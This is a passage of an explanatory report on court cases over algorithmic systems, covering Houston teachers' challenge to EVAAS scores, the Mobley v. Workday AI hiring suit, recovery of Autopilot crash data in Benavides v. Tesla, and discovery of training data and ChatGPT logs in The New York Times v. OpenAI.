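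The district argued that the Constitution did not guarantee teachers the ability to reproduce their scores to the last decimal place. Smith answered that the district used two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which could change everyone else's results. Because an error in one score could affect others, a teacher would need the data for all the teachers to be certain that her own score was right.

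Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method properly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured a teacher's effectiveness. Rothstein had agreed in his deposition that there was fairly good evidence that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The legal test is only whether a rational government could think such a measure useful, and Smith held that even a blunt measure meets that test. He also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it treated teachers unequally.

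The judge did not order SAS to disclose its code. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on secret calculations that deny people a fair procedure, the remedy is to end the policy while keeping the calculations secret. Criminal courts have faced a harder choice between disclosing the code of DNA software and doing without the evidence.

Smith's ruling only denied the district summary judgment on the fair-procedure claim, which could then have gone to trial. The parties settled in October 2017. According to a union statement reposted by Ravitch, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 towards legal costs, the teachers' union AFT announced. The district had already stopped using EVAAS by then, so the settlement mainly limited its future use of similar systems.

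### Mobley v. Workday: the claim

Unlike the Houston teachers, who knew their scores, job applicants usually don't know whether software scored them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and been rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs' rejections arrived within hours, which they see as a sign that no person had read the application.

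The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job's requirements and describes the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

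Mobley's main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it to. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intentionally discriminated. In July 2024 she let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to its software, according to the law firm Proskauer. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. His order did not end Mobley's private lawsuit.

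On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. People must choose to join a collective action, unlike a class action. The certification let Mobley's lawyers notify others with similar claims, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday kept the right to argue later that their situations were too different to be handled together. Lin did not find that the software discriminates. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

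### Testing outcomes without seeing inside

An expert can test software for disparate impact without its source code or weights, using only a list of applicants that shows each person's group and whether they passed. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the software passes 300 from the first and 200 from the second, the pass rates are 30% and 20%.

The simplest measure is the ratio between the two pass rates:

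20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline as a rule of thumb in 1978. It treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and 0.67 is below that. The guideline was written for race, sex and ethnic origin, but experts can do the same arithmetic for age groups.

The ratio takes no account of chance. If each group had only ten applicants, and three passed from one and two from the other, it would still be 0.67, although a single decision would have made the groups equal. Experts therefore also calculate how large a gap random variation would normally produce. Overall, 500 of the 2,000 applicants passed, or 25 per cent. If group membership made no difference, the standard deviation of the gap between the two pass rates would be:

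√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0194

The actual gap is 0.10, or about 5.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds to doubt that chance explained it. With only ten applicants in each group, the same pass rates would be about half a standard deviation apart.

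Conversely, a company with as many applications as Workday could have a gap in pass rates that is almost certainly real but too small to matter much to any applicant. With a million applicants in each group, for example, pass rates of 30 and 29.8 per cent would differ by about three standard deviations, but their ratio would be 0.99. Experts therefore usually report both measures.

Neither measure can identify the cause of the gap. Suppose the job requires a certificate, which 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second have. The software passes half of those with the certificate and a tenth of those without it, regardless of group. The first group then gets 250 + 50 = 300 passes and the second 125 + 75 = 200, as before. An employer could still have to justify requiring the certificate, but that is a separate issue from whether the software is biased. The same totals could also arise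 if the second group applied more often to employers that accept few people.

An expert with data on qualifications can compare similarly qualified applicants, but normally has to experiment to find out which input matters. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools use information such as gaps in employment and medical leave, which could put disabled applicants at a disadvantage, according to HR Dive (2026). An expert able to run the software could submit the same application with and without a two-year gap and see whether the score changed. The expert would still need applicants' data to show that disabled people have such gaps more often and that the lower scores kept them from being hired.

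### What discovery has reached

The plaintiffs have struggled to obtain even the basic list of outcomes. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A party has to produce only what it controls, and the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain this data from its customers on demand. But some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. In Houston, the school district had likewise said that it did not possess its vendor's code. When one organisation makes a system and another uses it, each can hold part of what an expert needs.

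Workday had tested its software for bias, but Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data from those tests. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data and that the purpose was to obtain legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned the bias testing, but Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of such tests so that privilege protects them. If many companies follow that advice, plaintiffs will often be unable to obtain the most direct evidence of what a developer knew.

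Beeler did order Workday to hand over the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, along with documents prepared for the agency that monitors federal contractors. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these records could show whether it knew of a possible disparity. They are a poor substitute for the missing data, because the standard workforce report counts employees by race, sex and type of job but omits their ages and any applicants the company rejected.

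The plaintiffs caused some of the delay themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in an order that their lawyers appeared not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents for months. The lawyers also failed to file a brief Beeler had requested on the bias tests and customer data. In January 2026 a judge said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

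### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its software discriminates. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, that they are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability, and that customers control the hiring decisions. Even if true, these points do not fully answer a disparate-impact claim, because a program that never receives an applicant's age can still give older people lower scores if it relies on something that varies with age. The claim that customers control the decisions could do more damage to the plaintiffs' case, because a low score harms an applicant only if it affects what a recruiter does.

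On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two briefs. Workday argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of people who joined the collective.

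Public accounts of the case have so far given no results from the plaintiffs' expert, only Workday's description of the expert's analysis. According to Workday, the expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs do not yet have even a comparison of pass rates to support the age claim, which 15,000 people have joined.

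Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not the features had any effect. According to the plaintiffs, a Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about eight offers for every 100 applications. This low offer rate also weakens the inference from Mobley's rejections. To measure the software's effect, an expert would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, along with their qualifications.

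Lin will hear both of Workday's challenges on March 9, 2027. She must decide whether the applicants' claims are similar enough to proceed together, which is a different question from whether the software discriminates.

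## Tesla Autopilot: recovering the car's own record of a crash

For more than a year, Tesla told the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* that it did not have a key record of how its Autopilot system had behaved before a fatal crash. People working for the plaintiffs then recovered the record from the car's computer and found that Tesla had received a copy within minutes of the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and awarded damages that would cost the company about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

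### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes this as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car.

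Card Sound Road is a rural two-lane road, mostly unlit. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour there, but McGee drove at 62 by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and left Autosteer running. He dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

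The two sides agreed on most of this, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He settled with the plaintiffs separately. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, both arguing that Tesla shared the blame because of how it had designed and described Autopilot.

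### Two copies of the data

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer gathers video, sensor readings and other data into a package that the company calls a snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the snapshot is normally handled. The car compresses it and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's system indexes it by the Autopilot computer's identification number, unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers, where another index lists them by trip. Tesla can then use the data to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software was detecting and doing.

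McGee's car crashed at 9:14 p.m. and immediately sent its snapshot to Tesla, according to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file removes the entry that the computer uses to find it and frees the space for other data, but the contents usually stay on the chip until something overwrites them. Tesla therefore had a copy on its servers, and an expert might still recover the car's copy if nobody used the computer too much in the meantime.

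### The police investigator's attempt

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol, who investigated the death, asked a Tesla lawyer, Ryan McCarthy, whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that McCarthy told him a letter would be enough and dictated what to put in it. Tesla sent Riso call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, among other things, but no data from the Autopilot computer. Riso's testimony appears in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which quotes the trial transcript at length, though its headline goes further than the judge's findings.

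In June 2019 Riso removed two computers from the wreck: the media control unit, which runs the touchscreen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. McCarthy arranged for him to take them to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables. The technician there, Michael Calafell, had never extracted data from an Autopilot unit. He plugged the media unit into another Tesla, copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. Calafell later swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

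Riso testified that he watched Calafell the whole time and never let the evidence out of his sight. His testimony concerned the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on an Autopilot unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and that these could have overwritten the snapshot. Riso could vouch for the unit itself, but he had no way of knowing whether the data on it had changed.

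### How the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched its indexes for the car's Autopilot computer and for the trip, found no entry for either, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court it had no more log data to hand over.

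That August, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who publishes data from damaged Teslas and was advising the plaintiffs, strongly opposed this. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would have recommended switching it on to someone who wanted the evidence destroyed.

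The parties eventually agreed on a method and inspected the computers together on October 30, 2024. Forensic engineers copied the Autopilot unit's memory bit for bit, including the parts the computer treated as empty. An expert can search such a copy without altering the original, and the other side's expert can repeat the search. Within minutes of opening the copy, Greentheonly found crash data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days he used the data to make an augmented video.

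Moore also found the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The plaintiffs could now ask for that particular file and use the checksum to confirm they had received it, since two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical. Electrek reports that Tesla then produced the file, with logs showing that it had been on the company's servers since 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida) on the day of the crash, two minutes after the collision.

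Greentheonly did not testify, so Moore explained the data to the jury. The hacker says Tesla has since restricted access to crash data and that he could not recover it from a similar accident today. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend more on Tesla's own searches.

### Tesla's explanation

Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot since before the lawsuit, and called its failure to produce it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had indexed the snapshot properly and that someone there later tried to delete it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

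The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the alleged defect as proven, and in April 2025 she refused both. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. By then, three months before the trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had requested, so the delay had wasted their time and money but had not weakened their case. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert fees reasonably connected with obtaining and testing the snapshot. Because the data had survived, she did not have to decide what a jury should assume about missing evidence, an issue the New York Times has raised in its spoliation claims against OpenAI.

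The jury heard about the dispute anyway. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses testified about nothing else. According to the motion, the plaintiffs offered this evidence to support punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Near the end of the trial, Bloom ruled that the evidence was irrelevant for that purpose, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, later told the press she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was guessing at their reasons, but her remark supports Tesla's concern that the jury punished it for concealment the judge had not found.

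### What the car detected

From the data, both sides agreed that in its last seconds before the crash the car had detected a stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of any of them. The emergency brakes and the forward collision warning could both operate at up to 90 miles per hour, but neither activated. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert, but it recorded no reason for switching off.

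The augmented video marks a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet. The plaintiffs also claimed that separate radar data, which Tesla had produced late, showed the car detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At a steady 62 miles per hour, or 91 feet per second, these distances correspond to the following times:

| Event | Distance to impact | Time to impact |
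|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the Tahoe (plaintiffs' claim) | over 350 feet | over 3.8 seconds |
| Video marks a vehicle | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot switches off (undisputed) | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Video marks a pedestrian | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road needs roughly 180 feet to stop. If the brakes had come on at 170 feet, the Model S would still have hit the Tahoe, but at less than 20 miles per hour. At 350 feet, a warning alone might have prevented the crash, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled about 140 feet before braking and stopped after a total of about 320 feet. The plaintiffs therefore had good reason to want the radar data as well as the video. But a radar echo from a stationary object is limited evidence, because road signs and bridges also produce echoes, and a car that braked for all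 of them would be dangerous.

Tesla argued that the detections could not have triggered the brakes. It said they came from "shadow mode", which analysed the scene to gather data for future features but could not steer or brake. Its emergency braking was designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle directly ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was parked side-on beyond the junction. The video shows the software planning a path straight through the Tahoe. This is consistent with Tesla's explanation that the functions driving the car did not use the detection, but the plaintiffs saw it as evidence of a bad design.

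Accounts of the alerts differ. Bloom's list of undisputed facts includes a message that cruise control would not brake, followed by 66 seconds without any other alert before the crash, although the same list also includes a visual alert when Autopilot switched off. Tesla's motion lists one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel, while Tesla said the car had detected them on it throughout the last 20 seconds. The car had no camera watching the driver and inferred the position of his hands from the force on the steering wheel. That force does not show where a driver is looking, and McGee was apparently holding the wheel while looking at the floor.

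### Turning the record into a video

The raw files contain camera images and timed entries for the car's speed, the objects it detected, its planned path and many other quantities. To make an augmented video, someone must select entries, match them to the right frames and draw them over the footage. The video is much easier for a jury to follow, but it can suggest more than the data supports. A box around a pedestrian means the software had classified something as a pedestrian by that moment, but it doesn't show whether the braking system received that information. A line through the Tahoe might look like a decision to hit it, although McGee was controlling the speed with the accelerator.

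Both sides relied on the video. Smith told the jury that it showed McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. A driver who saw the junction from 1,000 feet away would have had 11 seconds, and Smith could not have meant the two seconds after the software marked the Tahoe. Schreiber argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. These arguments are compatible, because the driver and the car could both have failed to do what they should have done.

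### Was the design defective?

The jury had to decide the second question under Florida law, which has two tests for a design defect. A design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unsafe. Jurors must also consider the state of technology when the company made the car. The snapshot contained no evidence of what consumers expected in 2019 or what a reasonable carmaker would have built, so the plaintiffs relied on Moore and Cummings.

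They criticised Tesla partly for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could switch it on while driving on Card Sound Road. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions, but Tesla did not respond. Moore testified that map data in the car marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone". Tesla said it had flagged the road for reduced speed, which would fit the 45-mile-per-hour limit. The flag shows that the software could distinguish such roads, which made it harder to argue that restricting Autopilot by location was technically impossible, but it doesn't prove that Tesla had classed the road as off limits.

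Tesla's main answer was that, of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use it. Tesla considered the CT6 a poor comparison because Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Moore and Cummings also faulted the way Tesla monitored drivers, and the car's logs were more damaging on this point. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for ignoring warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this without changing how he could use the system. Cummings thought a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended his access before the crash. Tesla replied that at the time only four cars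 monitored drivers with a camera and that checking for hands on the wheel was the best practice.

The experts conceded several points about causation. Moore agreed that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Other drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Cummings called it speculative to say that McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, but she maintained that he had become complacent because he trusted the car to compensate for him. Moore had also never concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated. Tesla tested the top-rated driver-assistance cars from 2019 and reported that none could have avoided the collision. The plaintiffs objected that the test conditions differed from those of the crash, and Bloom partly granted their motion to exclude the tests and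 related testimony.

### What Tesla had told drivers

Tesla's marketing mattered under the consumer-expectation test. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was confident its radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, whether or not Autopilot was on. That is hard to reconcile with the later defence that the car could brake only for the rear of a vehicle in its lane. Tesla replied that Musk had also warned that Autopilot did not deal with stop signs, and that McGee had never heard his statements. McGee gave mixed evidence about his own expectations. He knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

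Bloom allowed Musk's statements about Autopilot in general as evidence because they could help jurors judge what an ordinary consumer would expect. She excluded those clearly about the future or only about fully self-driving cars, although Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers used some of them anyway. Evidence that the marketing misled people was limited. Cummings had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

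Tesla had also published safety reports suggesting that its cars crashed far less often with Autopilot on. Mendel Singer, a statistician serving as an expert for the plaintiffs, criticised these figures. Such comparisons can mislead because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on highways, 10 million of them will produce about 3.3 crashes. If only 30 per cent of ordinary miles are on highways, 10 million of those will produce about 7.8, so Autopilot will appear more than twice as safe.

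### The verdict

Bloom granted Tesla summary judgment on the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Midpage (2025). The claims of defective design and failure to warn went to a three-week trial. On August 1, 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found for the plaintiffs. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and Tesla's share of the fault at 33 per cent, leaving 67 per cent to McGee. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share of the fault does not reduce. Tesla's bill was therefore:

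33% × $129 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

The verdict does not identify which defect the jurors found. They could have objected to where Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot, how it monitored them, when the car braked or what Tesla warned drivers about. They also did not have to agree with the plaintiffs about the missing data. The finding that Tesla was partly at fault therefore does not establish that the emergency brakes should have activated.

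Thadani and Siddiqui count two earlier trials that Tesla won and at least four cases that it settled. *Molander v. Tesla*, a California case, concerned a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at about 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died and his two passengers were seriously injured. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury decided, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

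That question was whether something had gone wrong with Lee's car in particular. In *Benavides* the equivalent claim failed before trial, and the plaintiffs won by attacking a design that McGee's car shared with others. They did not have to persuade the jury that Autopilot was on, because the data had already established that. A car that works as its maker intended can still have a defective design, so Tesla's explanation of why the brakes stayed off was not a complete defence.

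### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla challenged the experts' reliability, the evidence about Musk and the missing data, and the jury's conclusion that McGee's recklessness was not the only cause of the crash. The punitive damages may be more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla bases the cap on its own share of the compensatory damages, about $42.6 million, which would limit punitive damages to roughly $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, the limit would be $387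 million, and the award would be well within it.

Tesla also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Before trial, Bloom had distinguished *Banner* because that case appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla says the plaintiff in *Banner* had offered essentially the same evidence.

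On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla the same day. The Chamber objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that were not standard in the industry. It lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

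## The New York Times v. OpenAI: getting at the training data and chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI products. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, Ziff Davis and other publishers have brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the publishers' cases, including the Times's, together with lawsuits by book authors. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

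According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' joint brief of July 2026, two factual questions have shaped discovery: how much of their work OpenAI copied to train its models, and how often ChatGPT reproduces it for users. The answer to the first is in the training data, and the answer to the second is in the logs of users' conversations. The logs can show two kinds of copying. One is regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training data word for word or nearly so. The other comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT fetches a web page while answering and draws on its text. This can happen even with an article that was never in the training data.

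Unlike the Tesla plaintiffs, who needed one file from one car, the publishers suing OpenAI sought training data and chat logs far too large for anyone to read. The parties therefore argued over who would search them, with which tools, and how many conversations the publishers would get.

### The inspection room for training data

In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing which of its articles were in the training data. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. They proposed that the plaintiffs do the searching, and Wang ordered this. OpenAI provided laptops in a single room in San Francisco, which the parties called the sandbox. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to fly across the country to use it.

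A room like this lets a company show its data to outsiders without letting copies leave, but it also gives the company control over the experts' tools. In November 2024, the publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

On November 20 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines, the simulated computers set aside for the inspection. OpenAI declined to join the filing and disputed its account, according to The Verge's *Openai erases evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI says on its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change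 wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its searches. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

The publishers lost their experts' work, which they could repeat only by spending more time in the room. Neither side claimed that any training data had disappeared. The publishers used the episode to argue that OpenAI should do the searching itself, and they say they then spent three months negotiating which searches it would run.

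Much of this searching used n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. If *n* is 10, a 500-word article contains 491 overlapping runs. One match in the training data might be a famous quotation or a sentence from a press release. If nearly all 491 match in the same place, the data almost certainly contains the article. The method finds exact copies well but can miss a paraphrase entirely.

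### Keeping chats that users had deleted

The publishers asked for chat logs related to their content in May 2024. In its December objection to producing them, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, after which only limited information, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every mention of the Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. The parties therefore agreed to use a sample.

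Some conversations never reach long-term storage because users delete them or choose a temporary chat. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep these too. At a conference that month, she described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. According to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, OpenAI later objected that there was not "a single piece of evidence" that such users were more likely to delete their chats.

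On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. Her order, Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), also records OpenAI's earlier objection that users ask for deletion and that many privacy laws provide for it. According to a second order three days later, Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI immediately challenged the first, arguing that the few conversations it had destroyed could not matter much because it was already keeping tens of billions.

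That argument assumes that the deleted conversations resembled the rest. As with Idaho's discarded budget records, the amount that remains doesn't help if the missing part was different. But Wang's hypothetical was also a guess, and her order required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats of many people who had nothing to do with the case. Stein left the order in place in June 2025, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI says it later won back its users' control over their chats.

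### How large a sample?

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June 2025. The publishers then asked Wang to order 120 million, but eventually accepted 20 million, at least as a first step. In August they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had picked from an index OpenAI had given them months earlier. The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out business and education accounts and the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

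Twenty million is at most 0.2 per cent of "tens of billions", but with a random sample the number of relevant conversations matters more than the percentage. The publishers and their expert estimated, when arguing about sample size, that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations would be relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, or about 14 if the expected count is 200. The actual count would normally fall within two standard deviations, about 28 conversations or 14 per cent, of the expected figure. This is accurate enough to estimate the overall rate of relevant conversations.

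The Times also wanted to see how the problem had changed over time, according to The Decoder. If 200 relevant conversations were spread evenly over 24 months, each month would have about eight, but chance could easily make that three or fourteen. A sample of 120 million would give about 50 a month, usually between about 36 and 64. The smaller sample could therefore support an estimate for the whole period but might miss a large change from one month to the next, for example after OpenAI introduced a filter.

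The publishers made their estimate to plan the sample, before they had seen it. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), however, OpenAI called the estimate a concession that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant.

### Why the judges ordered all 20 million

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI refused and offered instead to use search terms and n-grams to find conversations containing the publishers' text and hand those over. For the rest it would supply only the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. OpenAI replied that the parties had agreed on which conversations to retrieve but had not yet discussed which of them it would hand over.

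Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She held that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. OpenAI wanted to show that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news, and the publishers were entitled to check that against the conversations. They might also find answers that replaced a visit to a newspaper's website without copying a sentence from it, and an n-gram search would miss those answers.

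She was also suspicious of OpenAI's motives, and asked why the company had removed identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI answered that it always removes such details before analysing what users write.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. A district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein found that they were neither, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had complained that Wang ignored its less intrusive proposal. Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

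### The users' interest

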